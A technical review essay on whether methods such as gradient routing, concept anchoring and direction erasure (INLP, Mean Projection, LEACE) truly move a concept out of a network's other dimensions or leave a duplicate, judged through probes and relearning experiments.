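Directions for related concepts can also overlap systematically. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) studied OthelloGPT, a transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Ordinary linear probes can classify each of the 64 squares as empty, held by the current player or held by the opponent with 99% accuracy. This takes 64 × 3 = 192 directions in a hidden state of 512 dimensions. They built a more compact probe that constructs each direction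 from a vector for the square and a vector for its contents. It also reached 99% accuracy, with 52 numbers per square and 2 per type of content.

All of the compact probe's directions therefore fit into a space of 52 × 2 = 104 dimensions. Telling a square's three possible contents apart takes two comparisons, so 64 squares take 128, and these can't all be independent in 104 dimensions. Removing one square's directions from the hidden state would probably change what the probe reads for some of the others. If red similarly shares directions with orange and pink, a method that moves only red has to separate it from them first.

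### Ranking and selecting dimensions

Telling whether information was moved or duplicated does not require ranking the dimensions, because the modification specifies which dimensions should hold the concept. Ranking is useful for describing the baseline, for instance by finding the single dimension of the unmodified model from which a probe can best detect red. If a probe on that dimension already reaches 97% accuracy, then 97% from dimension 1 of the modified model is less impressive.

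Nobody can try every set of dimensions, since there are about 2 × 10²² ways to pick 10 out of 768. People use shortcuts instead:

- *Probe weights.* Train one full probe and rank the dimensions by the absolute size of their weights. This is cheap, but it inherits the problem that identical dimensions can share their weight in any proportion.
- *Greedy selection.* Find the best single dimension, then the one that adds most to it, and so on. With an ordinary linear probe, ranking 768 dimensions this way takes 768 + 767 + … + 1 = 295,296 newly trained probes.
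- *The Gaussian probe.* Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2020) made greedy selection affordable by fitting a multivariate normal distribution to the hidden states for each label. To get the distribution for a subset of dimensions, one just deletes the other entries from the mean and the covariance, so a single round of training covers every subset.
- *Mean differences.* Subtract the average hidden state for one label from the average for the other, and rank the dimensions by the size of the difference. This needs no probe.

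The Gaussian probe does badly when few of the informative dimensions follow a normal distribution. It is also nonlinear if each label has its own covariance, and may then select dimensions that a linear probe can't use.

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, showed that a good neuron ranking is different from a good probe. Earlier studies had mostly used the same probe to produce a ranking and to score it. Antverg and Belinkov tested both a linear probe and a Gaussian probe with rankings from probe weights, the Gaussian method and mean differences, each in normal and reversed order, plus a random order. The tests covered 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer in a multilingual version of BERT.

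In almost half of the combinations, every normal ranking beat the random one and every reversed ranking did worse than it, as hoped. In the others, the choice of probe could matter more than the ranking. Both the Gaussian and the linear probe sometimes used a random or reversed ranking and still beat the other probe using its own best dimensions. With small sets, the linear probe did better on the dimensions selected by the Gaussian method than on its own selection. Part of the Gaussian probe's advantage came from memorizing which words had which label.

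A high score for the top k dimensions can come from a strong probe rather than a good selection, so comparisons between sets of dimensions should use the same type of probe. A low rank also isn't evidence that a dimension lacks the concept. If the lowest-ranked dimensions still held a fair amount of information, we would expect good scores even with the rankings reversed. In most of the combinations they tested, Antverg and Belinkov could also set about 400 of the 768 dimensions in layer 2 to zero without changing the model's output.

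### One direction against 1,024 dimensions

A single direction can predict a concept as well as the whole hidden state does, even if other directions also carry the concept. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, compared the two in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model with 1,024 dimensions, using 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions chosen to be similar in length. Nabi subtracted the average hidden state of one group from that of the other and classified held-out prompts by their position along the resulting direction. At the best of 28 layers, this method classified 399 of the 400 prompts correctly (99.75%). A probe using the whole hidden state did equally well at its own best layer.

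A linear probe for a yes-or-no concept always uses a single direction, because a weighted sum of several directions is another direction. Nabi is therefore wrong to argue that if the distinction were encoded across several directions, the full probe would have combined them and done better than any single one. Nabi also compared the full probe with the direction of its own weights, and those two scores had to match, apart from small differences in the threshold.

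The mean-difference result is more informative, because that direction wasn't guaranteed to be as good as the trained one. It shows that one easily computed direction is enough for these prompts. A single dimension may not be enough, since the direction can give weight to all 1,024 of them.

Nor does a match settle what the rest of the space carries. Suppose that

$$h_1 = 2y + n_1, \qquad h_2 = 2y + 3n_2$$

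where y is +1 or −1 and n₁ and n₂ are independent standard normal noise. The best linear probe has weights proportional to (9, 1) and scores 98.2%. No probe on both dimensions can do better, so this direction is sufficient. But a probe on the perpendicular direction, (−1, 9), still scores 72.3%.

The mean difference, here (1, 1), is a special case because removing it leaves the two groups with the same average in everything that remains, so a linear probe trained with the usual loss gains nothing there. This follows from how the direction is computed and would be true even if the concept were spread evenly over every dimension. In this example the mean difference is also a worse predictor, at 89.7%.

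Nabi's scores are so close to perfect that a second copy with its own noise could hardly have improved them. A classifier given only the words in each prompt, with more weight on distinctive ones, scored 96%, so the label is probably readable from any part of the hidden state that encodes vocabulary. Nabi acknowledges the overlap with vocabulary and doesn't claim to have found a general direction for reasoning.

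In the middle layers, the mean difference and the probe's weights pointed in noticeably different directions, with a cosine similarity as low as about 0.73, yet both classified almost perfectly. Nabi correctly infers that several directions can give near-perfect accuracy. But this is weak evidence for a second copy of the information, because two directions that similar may both succeed by using the component they share.

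### Two scores for "one concept, one dimension"

People who work on *disentanglement*, the attempt to build models with a separate dimension for each concept, already have scores for how well this worked. The *mutual information gap* compares the two dimensions that individually reveal the most about a concept y. If these are h₍₁₎ and h₍₂₎, then

$$\text{gap} = \frac{I(h_{(1)};\, y) - I(h_{(2)};\, y)}{H(y)}$$

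where H(y) is the uncertainty about y before seeing anything, which is 1 bit if half of the examples are red. The gap is 1 if one dimension determines the concept and no other dimension says anything about it. It is 0 if the two best dimensions are equally informative.

*Completeness* takes all D dimensions into account. It starts from a measure of each dimension's importance for predicting the concept, such as the absolute size of its weight in a full probe, and converts these into shares pᵢ that add up to 1. Then

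$$\text{completeness} = 1 + \sum_{i=1}^{D} p_i \log_D p_i$$

This is 1 if a single dimension has all the importance and 0 if every dimension has the same share.

The gap can miss a copy that is thinly spread. In the earlier example, red was spread over 63 dimensions, each with a signal of 0.25, and a probe got 59.9% from any one of them and 97.6% from all of them together. Suppose dimension 1 now also carries red, with a signal of 2 and independent noise. Dimension 1 holds 0.91 bits and each of the others only about 0.04, so the gap is 0.87, close to the 0.91 it would be if the others were empty. Yet if dimension 1 were zeroed, a linear probe could still get 97.6% from the other 63.

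Completeness does much better here. The full probe's weights are proportional to the signals, so dimension 1 has only 2 / 17.75, or 11%, of the total weight, and completeness is 0.03. Completeness does worse if dimension 2 is an exact copy of dimension 1, noise included, and the other 62 dimensions are empty. It is then 0.83 if the full probe splits its weight evenly between the two and 1 if the probe happens to put all its weight on dimension 1. The gap is correctly 0 in both cases.

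| Where the concept is | Gap | Completeness | Remainder probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in dimension 1 | 0.91 | 1 | 50% |
| Exact copy in dimension 2 | 0 | 0.83 to 1 | 97.7% |
| Thin copy over 63 dimensions | 0.87 | 0.03 | 97.6% |

A sparse probe, like the gap, would have trouble detecting the thin copy. It scores 97.7% with one dimension and 99.8% with all 64, so most people would stop at one. Testing the other 63 dimensions individually wouldn't help much. With 100 held-out examples, chance moves a score by about 5 percentage points, so 59.9% would hardly stand out among 63 tests.

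This could matter when people choose between training methods. If they select for a high gap, a method that spreads the old copy of red over many dimensions will look almost as good as one that removes it.

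## When training assigns a concept to chosen dimensions, does it leave the others?

Researchers can train a network to put a concept in chosen dimensions, but in the most thorough test of this, the concept left the other dimensions only when training also penalized what they contained. For language models and the colour transformer, there is good evidence that the concept reached the chosen dimension, but much less evidence about whether it left the others.

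### How gradient routing works

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, control where a network learns something by controlling which weights can learn from which examples. Ordinary training measures the error L on an example and then calculates, from the output back to the input, how a small change in each internal value would change L. These gradients determine how the weights change. Gradient routing multiplies them by factors α that depend on the example's label. For an internal value v that feeds into later values u, the modified gradient is

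$$\frac{\tilde{\partial} L}{\tilde{\partial} v} = \sum_{u} \alpha_{(v,u)} \, \frac{\tilde{\partial} L}{\tilde{\partial} u} \, \frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. An α of 0 blocks the gradient along one path. In code, one can get the same effect on a hidden state h with a mask m of ones and zeros by replacing h with

$$m \odot h + (1 - m) \odot \text{stop}(h)$$

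where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and stop() keeps a value but lets no gradient through. The result always equals h, so the mask affects what the network learns from an example but not what it computes for it.

A mask alone can't guarantee that a concept stays out of the other dimensions. It prevents an example from updating the weights that write to a dimension, but the dimension still takes a value when the model processes that example, and that value may well reveal what the example was.

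### Digits in two halves

Cloud and colleagues tested this with an autoencoder that compresses images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstructs them. They routed digits 0–4 to the top 16 numbers and digits 5–9 to the bottom 16. They then trained two new decoders, which they call *certificates*, each to reconstruct all ten digits from one half of the encoding. This training doesn't change the encoding.

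For digits 0 to 4, the bottom-half certificate is a remainder probe. It is a three-layer network, which makes it stronger than a linear probe, so its failure is better evidence that the information is gone.

It did fail on digits 0 to 4. Over 20 runs, its average error per pixel was 0.32 on those digits and 0.08 on digits 5 to 9, with very little variation between runs. Its reconstructions of 0 to 4 were nearly the same image every time. The top-half certificate had the opposite pattern, and the main decoder, which used all 32 numbers, reconstructed every digit well.

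The masks alone could not have produced this result. Cloud and colleagues also trained an ordinary autoencoder on digits 5 to 9 only, and half of its encoding was still enough to reconstruct digits 0 to 4 with an error of 0.08. Strokes and loops are probably useful for any digit, so an encoder that learns to represent a 9 can also represent a 4.

They therefore added two penalties to the training loss:

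$$L = L_{\text{reconstruction}} + 0.003\,L_{\text{L1}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{correlation}}$$

The L1 penalty is the sum of the absolute values of the 32 numbers, and the correlation penalty discourages the two halves from varying together. The masks apply only to the gradient of the reconstruction error. When the input is a 3, the bottom half gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, but the L1 penalty still pushes its 16 numbers towards zero, which discourages the model from storing the 3 there.

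The table below lists the errors of the bottom-half certificate for different versions of the training. "Separate decoders" means Cloud and colleagues trained one main decoder for each group of digits.

| Training | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Routing, both penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Routing, both penalties, separate decoders | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Routing, L1 penalty only | 0.28 | 0.11 |
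| Routing, no penalties | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Routing, no penalties, separate decoders | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| No routing, both penalties | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| No routing, no penalties | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| No routing, trained on 5–9 only, weaker L1 penalty | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| No routing, trained on 5–9 only, no penalties | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The two rows with routing and separate decoders give the clearest comparison, because they differ only in the penalties. The error on digits 0 to 4 is 0.33 with the penalties and 0.09 without them. An error of 0.09 is almost as low as in an ordinary autoencoder, so without the penalties the bottom half contains a nearly complete duplicate of digits that were never routed to it. The penalties aren't enough on their own either, since without routing they raise the error only to 0.13.

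With routing, no penalties and a single decoder, the certificate failed on all ten digits, including those the bottom half was supposed to encode. Most likely, the bottom half ended up with almost no information about any digit. If so, 0.32 is roughly the error of a certificate that gets almost no information about the digit, and the main result would be close to chance.

Of the experiments here, this one comes closest to providing all six scores. The routed model has results for all dimensions, the chosen dimensions and the remainder. In the unrouted model, the two halves are interchangeable, so the bottom-half certificate's error is a fair estimate for both. Digits 0 to 4 were readable from both halves without routing but only from the top half with it, so we can say they moved.

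More precisely, training moved the information needed to *draw* digits 0 to 4. If the bottom half is close to zero for these digits and not for digits 5 to 9, the bottom half alone still shows which group a digit belongs to. A probe for "this digit is below 5" might therefore do well on the bottom half, even though the certificate fails there. Whether a concept counts as having left depends on what the probe is trained to predict.

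Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that the clean split required a lot of tuning. The certificate did worse on the digits routed elsewhere over a wide range of settings, but the gap was usually smaller than in the main result. They call the separation "unnatural" for this task and say it requires heavy regularization.

They also tried routing in a ResNet that sorts photographs into 100 classes, sending half of the classes to each half of the channels in its last convolutional layer. Here the certificates consisted of pooling and one linear layer, so they were essentially linear probes. The split was again strong, but the network's accuracy fell significantly. Quick checks suggested that routing caused both effects and that the L1 penalty only strengthened the split, so the need for a penalty may depend on the task. Splitting a middle layer required an extra convolutional layer at the start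 of the decoders to break the *residual connection*, a path that carries values past a layer unchanged. Transformers have such connections around every layer.

### California in one dimension

Cloud and colleagues also applied gradient routing to a language model with 303 million parameters and 20 layers, which they trained on educational web text. Wherever the next token was " California", they blocked the gradients in layers 6 to 18 to every dimension of the residual stream except dimension 0. In those layers, those predictions could update only the weights that write to dimension 0.

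They checked the result in two ways. A language model scores each token by comparing its final hidden state with a vector for that token. The vector for " California" was the most closely aligned with dimension 0, followed by those for its variants and then by those for " Oregon", " Colorado" and " Texas". They also added −30 to dimension 0 after layer 10 while the model generated text, using a negative number because the California tokens lie on the negative side of the dimension. Four of the five steered samples they print mention California, compared with none of the five unsteered ones.

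So later layers use dimension 0, and changing it makes the model write about California. This is good evidence that dimension 0 can steer the model's output, but the results would look the same if a second copy of the concept were spread over the other dimensions, since adding to one copy can work even when the other is present. Neither check examines the remaining dimensions. It would have been more informative to set dimension 0 to zero in a text about Sacramento and see whether the model could still predict " California".

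The other dimensions may also learn a second copy, because the masks apply only where the model *predicts* the word. Once the word is in the text, predicting what follows it, perhaps "wine" or "legislature", trains every dimension in the usual way. A remainder probe at the word itself would therefore very probably detect California. The result at the position just before it is harder to guess.

Cloud and colleagues' *absorption* hypothesis would favour a move over duplication. Under this hypothesis, routing some of the data to a region creates features there that are also useful for related data. Because the region takes part in every prediction, those features reduce the error on unrouted examples too, so learning the same features elsewhere would reduce it little further. The presence of Oregon and Texas in dimension 0 supports the claim that the features are useful for related data. A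 remainder probe would test whether they are also learned elsewhere.

### What deletion and relearning reveal

The best evidence on whether a concept leaves the other dimensions comes from experiments in which Cloud and colleagues deleted the chosen region and then tried to bring the knowledge back. They first trained a 28-million-parameter transformer on children's stories, aiming to remove its knowledge of stories that mention trees, forests or woodland. They added 64 neurons to each of the first five layers, routed the tokens typical of those stories to the new neurons, and deleted these neurons after training, a method they call *Expand, Route, Ablate*.

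Here too, the training did more than block gradients. For the most strongly routed tokens, it multiplied the gradients to the original neurons by −0.75, so those neurons learned to predict the tokens worse. This could keep knowledge about trees out of them, but it also makes the effect of deleting the new neurons harder to interpret. The original neurons might keep the knowledge but lower the probability of the right answer, while the new neurons raise it. Deleting the new neurons would then make the predictions much worse even though no knowledge had left the rest of the model.

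Cloud and colleagues raise this worry themselves. In preliminary measurements, they compared the model after deletion with one that had never seen the tree stories. The model after deletion did worse on tokens they had not routed and better on tokens they had routed. If the original neurons were just suppressing the routed tokens, we would expect roughly the opposite.

They then retrained the models on 64 tree stories to see how much of the lost performance returned. When every tree story was labelled, the most robust method was training a new model without those stories. Retraining on the 64 stories undid most of the effect of RMU, the method that corrupts hidden states. After a correction for the general damage it causes, the Expand, Route, Ablate method was only about as robust as RMU, which is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

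The method did better when only some of the tree stories had labels. It then beat even retraining from scratch on filtered data, because a filter can't remove unlabelled stories. The absorption hypothesis predicts this result, which is probably the strongest evidence for it, but the method also made performance on ordinary stories worse.

A larger test used a model with 700 million parameters. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as " virus" and "RNA", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers, and later deleted those neurons. They trained the damaged model on general web text for 32 steps and then on two virology texts for 20 steps. They measured the loss (lower is better) on other virology texts and on general text:

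| Text | Before deletion | After deletion | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 2.596 | 4.283 | 2.778 |
| Virology, without the routed tokens | 2.567 | 4.205 | 2.738 |
| General web text | 2.925 | 4.864 | 2.957 |

After retraining, the loss was still 0.182 above its original level on virology but only 0.032 above it on general text. This gap hardly shrinks when the 20 routed tokens are excluded, so the effect extends beyond those tokens.

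But deleting the neurons raised loss more on general text than on virology, by 1.939 against 1.687, so the model clearly used them for much more than virology. Retraining then reversed 89% of the increase on virology. The retraining also used about 4 million tokens of general text and only two virology texts, which would favour general text even if routing had achieved nothing. Deleting the same neurons from an unrouted model and retraining it the same way would show how much of the remaining gap is due to routing. Cloud and colleagues ran a similar control on the children's stories, and deleting the extra neurons from an unrouted model had a negligible effect.

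Relearning tests the network's weights, whereas a remainder probe tests its hidden states. If knowledge comes back after a handful of examples, some of it probably survived. Slow relearning is better evidence of removal, although a different set of examples might restore the knowledge faster.

Selective Gradient Masking, a successor from 2025, also lets developers delete unwanted knowledge, by training examples of it to update only a reserved set of weights that can later be removed. As in Expand, Route, Ablate, the reserved weights can write to every dimension of the residual stream, so there are no chosen dimensions to leave out and a remainder probe can't be used. The nearest equivalent is to delete the reserved weights and train a new full probe on the resulting hidden states.

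### Pulling a concept into place

Sparse Concept Anchoring acts on the hidden states themselves. In their colour autoencoder, Fraser and Wielopolski add terms to the training loss that depend on where each hidden state lies. For a hidden state h of length 1 and an anchor direction v, here (1, 0, 0, …), the main terms are

$$\text{anchor} = 1 - h \cdot v$$
$$\text{anti-anchor} = \max(0,\; h \cdot v)$$
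$$\text{anti-subspace} = \sum_{i \in D} h_i^2$$

where D is the set of reserved dimensions. The anchor term applies only to examples labelled red and pulls them towards v. The other two apply to every example and push it away from a direction or out of the reserved dimensions. A further term separates hidden states that lie very close together.

The labels are sparse and unreliable. Pure red gets its label only 8% of the time, and similar colours sometimes get it too. According to *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, a post about the same experiments, this is meant to imitate the incomplete labels one might have for an abstract concept.

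Because h has length 1, the anchor term shrinks the values in the other dimensions as it raises h₁. But even at an anchor loss of 0.01, those values have a combined length of 0.14, which may be enough for a probe to detect the concept. No term directly penalizes a probe's success on the remaining dimensions.

### Two ways a deletion can go wrong

Deleting the chosen dimension can fail in two independent ways. The dimension may also encode other concepts, which the deletion then damages, or the assigned concept may remain encoded in other dimensions, so the deletion doesn't remove it. A remedy for one problem may not fix the other.

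Intrusion explains why deleting red from Fraser and Wielopolski's autoencoder without repulsion also raised the error on cyan, by 0.34. The model had put cyan, the opposite of red, at the negative end of the same dimension. A gentler intervention, which only reduces positive values in the red direction, left cyan unharmed, so using it alone would not have revealed the problem.

The version that spared cyan had an anti-subspace term on the red dimension and an anti-anchor term on the direction opposite to red. To clear the dimension, the repulsion was strong early in training, and the anchor term dominated later.

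Repulsion solved the intrusion problem but barely changed the error on red, which rose by 0.33 without it and 0.34 with it. Both figures are about what random answers would give, so red doesn't seem to have persisted outside its dimension in either version. This is weaker evidence than Cloud and colleagues' certificates, because the decoder had learned to read red from the first dimension and nobody trained a new decoder to look for it in the others. Fraser and Wielopolski expect a deleted concept to leave an imprint on the remaining dimensions that may still be detectable, for example in how the network rescales each hidden state to length 1.

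The published autoencoder is also unusually good. For each version, Fraser and Wielopolski trained 60 models and chose the one in which the damage from deletion best matched each colour's similarity to red. With repulsion, the R² of that match was 0.98 for the chosen model, but 0.86 ± 0.15 across all 60. In follow-up experiments described on Manifund, Fraser solved the problem of variation by redirecting the deleted concept to a defined target. That should make deletion more reliable, but it would make the error on red even less informative about the remaining dimensions, because the redirection largely determines the output.

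Training can also confine a concept to more than one dimension. In another experiment, Fraser and Wielopolski confined vivid colours to two of four dimensions. Deleting both dimensions raised the error on the four vivid colours they list by 0.16 to 0.33 and left black, grey and white intact.

The distinction between intrusion and persistence matters for the method's main claimed advantage. z0u argues that anchoring lets one calculate a limit on the side effects of a deletion in advance. If θ is the angle between a colour's hidden state and the anchor, removing the anchored component changes the state by |cos θ|, so the squared error should grow with cos² θ, as it did almost exactly in the autoencoder. This calculation concerns intrusion. It predicts how much the error on orange or cyan will rise when the red dimension is deleted, but not how much information about red a probe could still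 recover from the other dimensions.

The language model with California in dimension 0 might well have both problems. Dimension 0 also contains information about Oregon and Texas, so deleting it would probably affect them, and other dimensions may still contain information about California. In the digit autoencoder, each certificate tests for both problems at once. If the bottom half could reconstruct a 3, information about the 3 would have remained outside its own half and entered the half meant for digits 5 to 9.

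### Red in the colour transformer

Fraser's colour transformer has a vocabulary of 216 colours, with six levels each of red, green and blue. The labels apply to whole equations, so they don't identify which token is red, and only about 0.12% of equations have a label. Pure red accounts for 31% of the labelled equations, and the ten reddest colours account for 85%.

With the anchor term alone, red moved to dimension 1 but the other colours moved with it, which is intrusion again. Adding the anti-subspace term mostly fixed this. The timing also mattered, since a constant repulsion with the same total strength no longer kept moderately red colours at moderate values of h₁.

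The anchor term also pulled every token of a labelled equation towards dimension 1, including "+" and "=". Fraser changed the term to concentrate on whichever token was already closest to the anchor. It then pulled mainly on the red colour itself, although no label marked the colour's position.

In the final models, h₁ is highest for pure red, lower for similar colours and close to zero for the rest. Their accuracy on the colour sums is within 0.02 of the unanchored models', so anchoring seems to reduce accuracy very little. But a model that had red in dimension 1 and an old copy in other dimensions should be just as accurate.

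The full probes are linear regressions that decode a colour's position in the red, green and blue cube from all 64 dimensions. For each colour, Fraser trained a probe on the other 215 and tested it on the one left out, so no probe could do well by memorizing a colour's token. The probes worked about as well on anchored models as on unanchored ones, though Fraser describes the comparison as noisy.

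| Score | Unanchored model | Anchored model |
|---|---|---|
| Full probe | Decodes the colours | Decodes them about as well |
| Chosen-dimension probe | No accuracy given, but red is nearly unaligned with dimension 1 | No accuracy given, but red is strongly aligned |
| Remainder probe | None reported | None reported |

Fraser's account of these results, the updates on Manifund and the repository's readme all omit the two remainder scores. The other results fit a move and a duplication equally well, because the full score could stay unchanged in either case. The full scores are also averages over all 216 colours, so even a large change in how the model represents pure red would hardly affect them.

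Fraser could easily run the missing probe by repeating the same regressions on dimensions 2 to 64, in both kinds of model, and checking how well they place pure red. The probe would need to test whether these dimensions still distinguish pure red and its neighbours from other colours, rather than whether they encode the amount of red light. Yellow, magenta and white contain as much red light as pure red does but should have almost nothing in dimension 1, so their red component has to be somewhere in the other 63 dimensions for the full probe to decode it. A probe of those dimensions for the amount of red light would therefore almost certainly succeed, and this wouldn't count against the anchoring.

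Probing the "=" token, where the model produces its answer, would also be useful. Attention heads must bring information about both colours to that token, but the anchor term mostly acts on the colour tokens. So red could be well confined to its assigned dimensions at the word "red" and still be spread over many dimensions at "=".

According to Manifund, Fraser next plans to try interventions and to anchor an operation such as addition. The interventions would remove the anchored direction or zero the weights connected to it. Fraser expects near-random answers to equations that involve red and no change in the others. If the model kept solving the red equations, that would be strong evidence of a copy it can use. If it failed, we would know that it depends on dimension 1, but it could still have a copy it doesn't use.

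A later experiment may even need information about the anchored concept, such as red, to remain outside dimension 1. Fraser wants a model that can't complete "red + blue =" but can still judge whether "red + blue = purple" is true, as a small-scale analogue of a model that recognizes a harmful behaviour but can't produce it. If both tasks get their information about red from dimension 1, suppressing that dimension should damage both. The experiment can probably succeed only if the judging task can get that information from somewhere else.

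## If a concept's direction is erased, what does a newly trained probe still find?

Researchers can also remove a concept from a trained network, then train a new probe on what is left. In the best-known early case, new classifiers recovered most of the concept. Later methods reduce a new linear probe to chance accuracy by deleting a single direction. But this works however many copies of the concept the model has, so it doesn't show whether the concept was moved or duplicated.

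### Gender in word embeddings

Before transformers became standard, language software usually represented each word by one fixed list of numbers, its *word embedding*. These embeddings picked up gender stereotypes from their training text, and by 2018 two remedies were well known. Bolukbasi and colleagues' Hard-Debiased embeddings (2016) used ten pairs of words such as "he" and "she" to find a gender direction, then removed each word's component along it, except for words like "mother" whose definitions include gender. Zhao and colleagues' GN-GloVe (2018) trained new embeddings with most of the gender information in the last coordinate, so that users could drop that coordinate.

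Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested both. They excluded inherently gendered words and selected the 5,000 most biased of the rest, half male-biased and half female-biased, by each word's position along the "he" minus "she" direction in the original embeddings. They trained a new classifier on 1,000 of these words to predict gender association and tested it on the other 4,000. They also used k-means clustering to sort the 1,000 most biased words into two groups without labels. Chance accuracy is 50% in both tests.

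| Embeddings | Classifier, original | Classifier, debiased | Clusters, original | Clusters, debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-Debiased | 98.25% | 88.88% | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| GN-GloVe | 98.65% | 96.53% | 100% | 85.6% |

The classifier could draw curved boundaries, so its accuracy doesn't prove that a linear probe would have succeeded. The clusters are better evidence of that, because k-means separates two groups with a flat boundary, as a linear probe does, and had no labels to memorize.

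GN-GloVe is an early method similar to Fraser's project, since its training put a concept into one chosen dimension. If Gonen and Goldberg dropped the last coordinate, as the method intends, their probe scored 96.53% on the remaining dimensions, compared with 98.65% on ordinary embeddings trained on the same text, so training had removed hardly any gender information from those dimensions. Zhao and colleagues did penalize those dimensions, but the penalty only discouraged neutral words from having a component along one estimated gender direction. That is much weaker than pushing the values themselves towards zero, as Cloud and colleagues did with their digits.

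The classifiers may not have found *gender* itself. The most biased words include "bra", "sew" and "diets" on one side and "rookie", "teammates" and "knee surgery" on the other, so a classifier that could only tell clothes from sport would probably do quite well. Gonen and Goldberg give a similar explanation. After debiasing, "nurse" is no longer closer to explicitly feminine words, but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". We can't tell from the classifiers' accuracy whether this is a second copy of gender or just a set of topics that correlate with it.

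### Removing one direction after another

If one direction isn't enough, an obvious response is to keep going. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, turned this into a method called *iterative nullspace projection*, or INLP. For a yes-or-no concept it works like this:

1. Train a linear probe for the concept and take its weights w.
2. Remove the component along w from every hidden state, replacing h with h − (w·h / |w|²) w. The old probe now gives every input the same answer.
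3. Train a new probe on the changed hidden states.
4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than the most common answer.

Each round erases one direction, and every new direction is perpendicular to the earlier ones because no information remains along them for a probe to use.

Ravfogel and colleagues applied INLP to GloVe embeddings of strongly gendered words. A linear classifier could tell male from female words with 100% accuracy at first and 49.3% after 35 rounds. They also compared ten rounds of INLP with removing ten hand-picked directions, such as "woman" minus "man". New linear classifiers scored 54.4% after INLP and 80.7% after the hand-picked directions were removed. They concluded that the gender information spans "dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions".

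The number of INLP rounds doesn't tell us how many copies of a concept there are. The count of about 35 for gender doesn't mean that the embeddings contained about 35 copies of it, and Ravfogel and colleagues don't say that it does. For the same reason, we can't find the number of copies of red in the colour transformer by running INLP and counting the rounds.

### Two copies with unequal noise

As in the example used to interpret Nabi's results, suppose two dimensions carry red equally strongly, but one is noisier:

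$$h_1 = 2y + n_1, \qquad h_2 = 2y + 2n_2$$

Here y is again ±1, and n₁ and n₂ are independent standard normal noise. The best probe weights each dimension by its signal divided by its noise variance, which gives (2/1, 2/4) = (2, 0.5). Its accuracy is

$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{2^2 + 1^2}\right) = \Phi(2.24) = 98.7\%$$

INLP now deletes the direction (2, 0.5), or equivalently (4, 1). Only the perpendicular direction (−1, 4) is left, and along it the hidden state is

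$$-h_1 + 4h_2 = 6y - n_1 + 8n_2$$

After the first erasure, the noise has a standard deviation of √65, so a newly trained probe is right with probability Φ(6/√65), or 77%. Its accuracy falls to chance only after a second round of erasure, which leaves neither dimension.

Now suppose we delete the mean difference instead, which has the direction (1, 1). What remains is

$$h_1 - h_2 = n_1 - 2n_2$$

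and there is no y in it. A new probe is at chance after one deletion. As a probe, the direction (1, 1) is worse than the trained one, at 96.3% against 98.7%, but it is much better for erasing. The trained probe relies mostly on the cleaner dimension, so deleting its direction leaves a good part of the signal in the noisier one.

The same two copies therefore take two rounds with one method and one with the other. The number of rounds can also be wrong in both directions:

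| Hidden state | Dimensions with a signal | Rounds of INLP | Deletions of the mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 equal signals with equal, separate noise | 63 | 1 | 1 |
| Two equal signals with unequal noise | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Two exact copies, noise included | 2 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| Noise-cancelling: h₁ = y + n, h₂ = n | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In the first row, the best probe weights every dimension equally, so a single round of erasure removes 63 copies. With exact copies, the result depends on how the probe divides its weight. One round is enough if it weights both dimensions equally, but the second copy is untouched if it uses only dimension 1. In the last row, only one dimension has any signal, but the best probe uses both dimensions, with weights (1, −1). Deleting that direction leaves y + 2n, from which a new probe still gets 69% accuracy if n has a standard deviation of 1.

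When the noise is normal and the same for both labels, INLP finishes in one round only if the best probe's weights point along the mean difference. If the noise is also independent between dimensions, INLP needs at most one round for each distinct noise level. So the number of rounds partly reflects how uneven the noise is, and isn't a count of copies. The number of mean-difference deletions isn't one either, since it is always 1.

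### The same gap in real embeddings

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) tested *Mean Projection*, which deletes the mean difference between classes, on the gender data that Ravfogel and colleagues had used. One step lowered a new linear classifier's accuracy to 50.6%, while INLP needed 14 rounds to reach 50.51%. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022), which searches for the most effective directions to delete, also found that deleting one direction was enough to remove linearly readable gender.

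This is partly because Ravfogel and colleagues used a support vector machine as the probe, and its direction depends mainly on the examples near the boundary between the classes. Haghighatkhah and colleagues point out that this direction can fail to reflect where most of each class lies, so the class averages may stay well apart after it is deleted.

They also tested what the later rounds of INLP were doing. After 35 rounds, the embeddings matched human judgments of word similarity better than before, with a correlation of 0.489 instead of 0.373. Most of this improvement seems to have come from having fewer dimensions, rather than from removing subtle traces of gender that had distorted the similarities, because one Mean Projection followed by 34 *random* deletions gave 0.478 on average.

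A comparison on BERT makes counting copies look even less plausible. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) removed three grammatical properties and then trained new probes. *Amnesic probing* measures how a model's behaviour changes after such a removal. Each property has many classes, so one round of INLP can delete many directions. LEACE, a more recent method, needed as many directions as Mean Projection.

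| | Syntactic role | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 41 | 45 | 12 |
| Projections, INLP | 779 | 765 | 240 |
| Projections, Mean Projection or LEACE | 41 | 45 | 12 |
| Most common answer | 11.4% | 13.2% | 31.8% |
| New probe, original model | 76.8% | 90.0% | 92.4% |
| New probe after INLP | 9.7% | 10.8% | 33.9% |
| New probe after Mean Projection | 14.3% | 16.7% | 24.1% |
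| New probe after LEACE | 14.3% | 16.3% | 25.9% |

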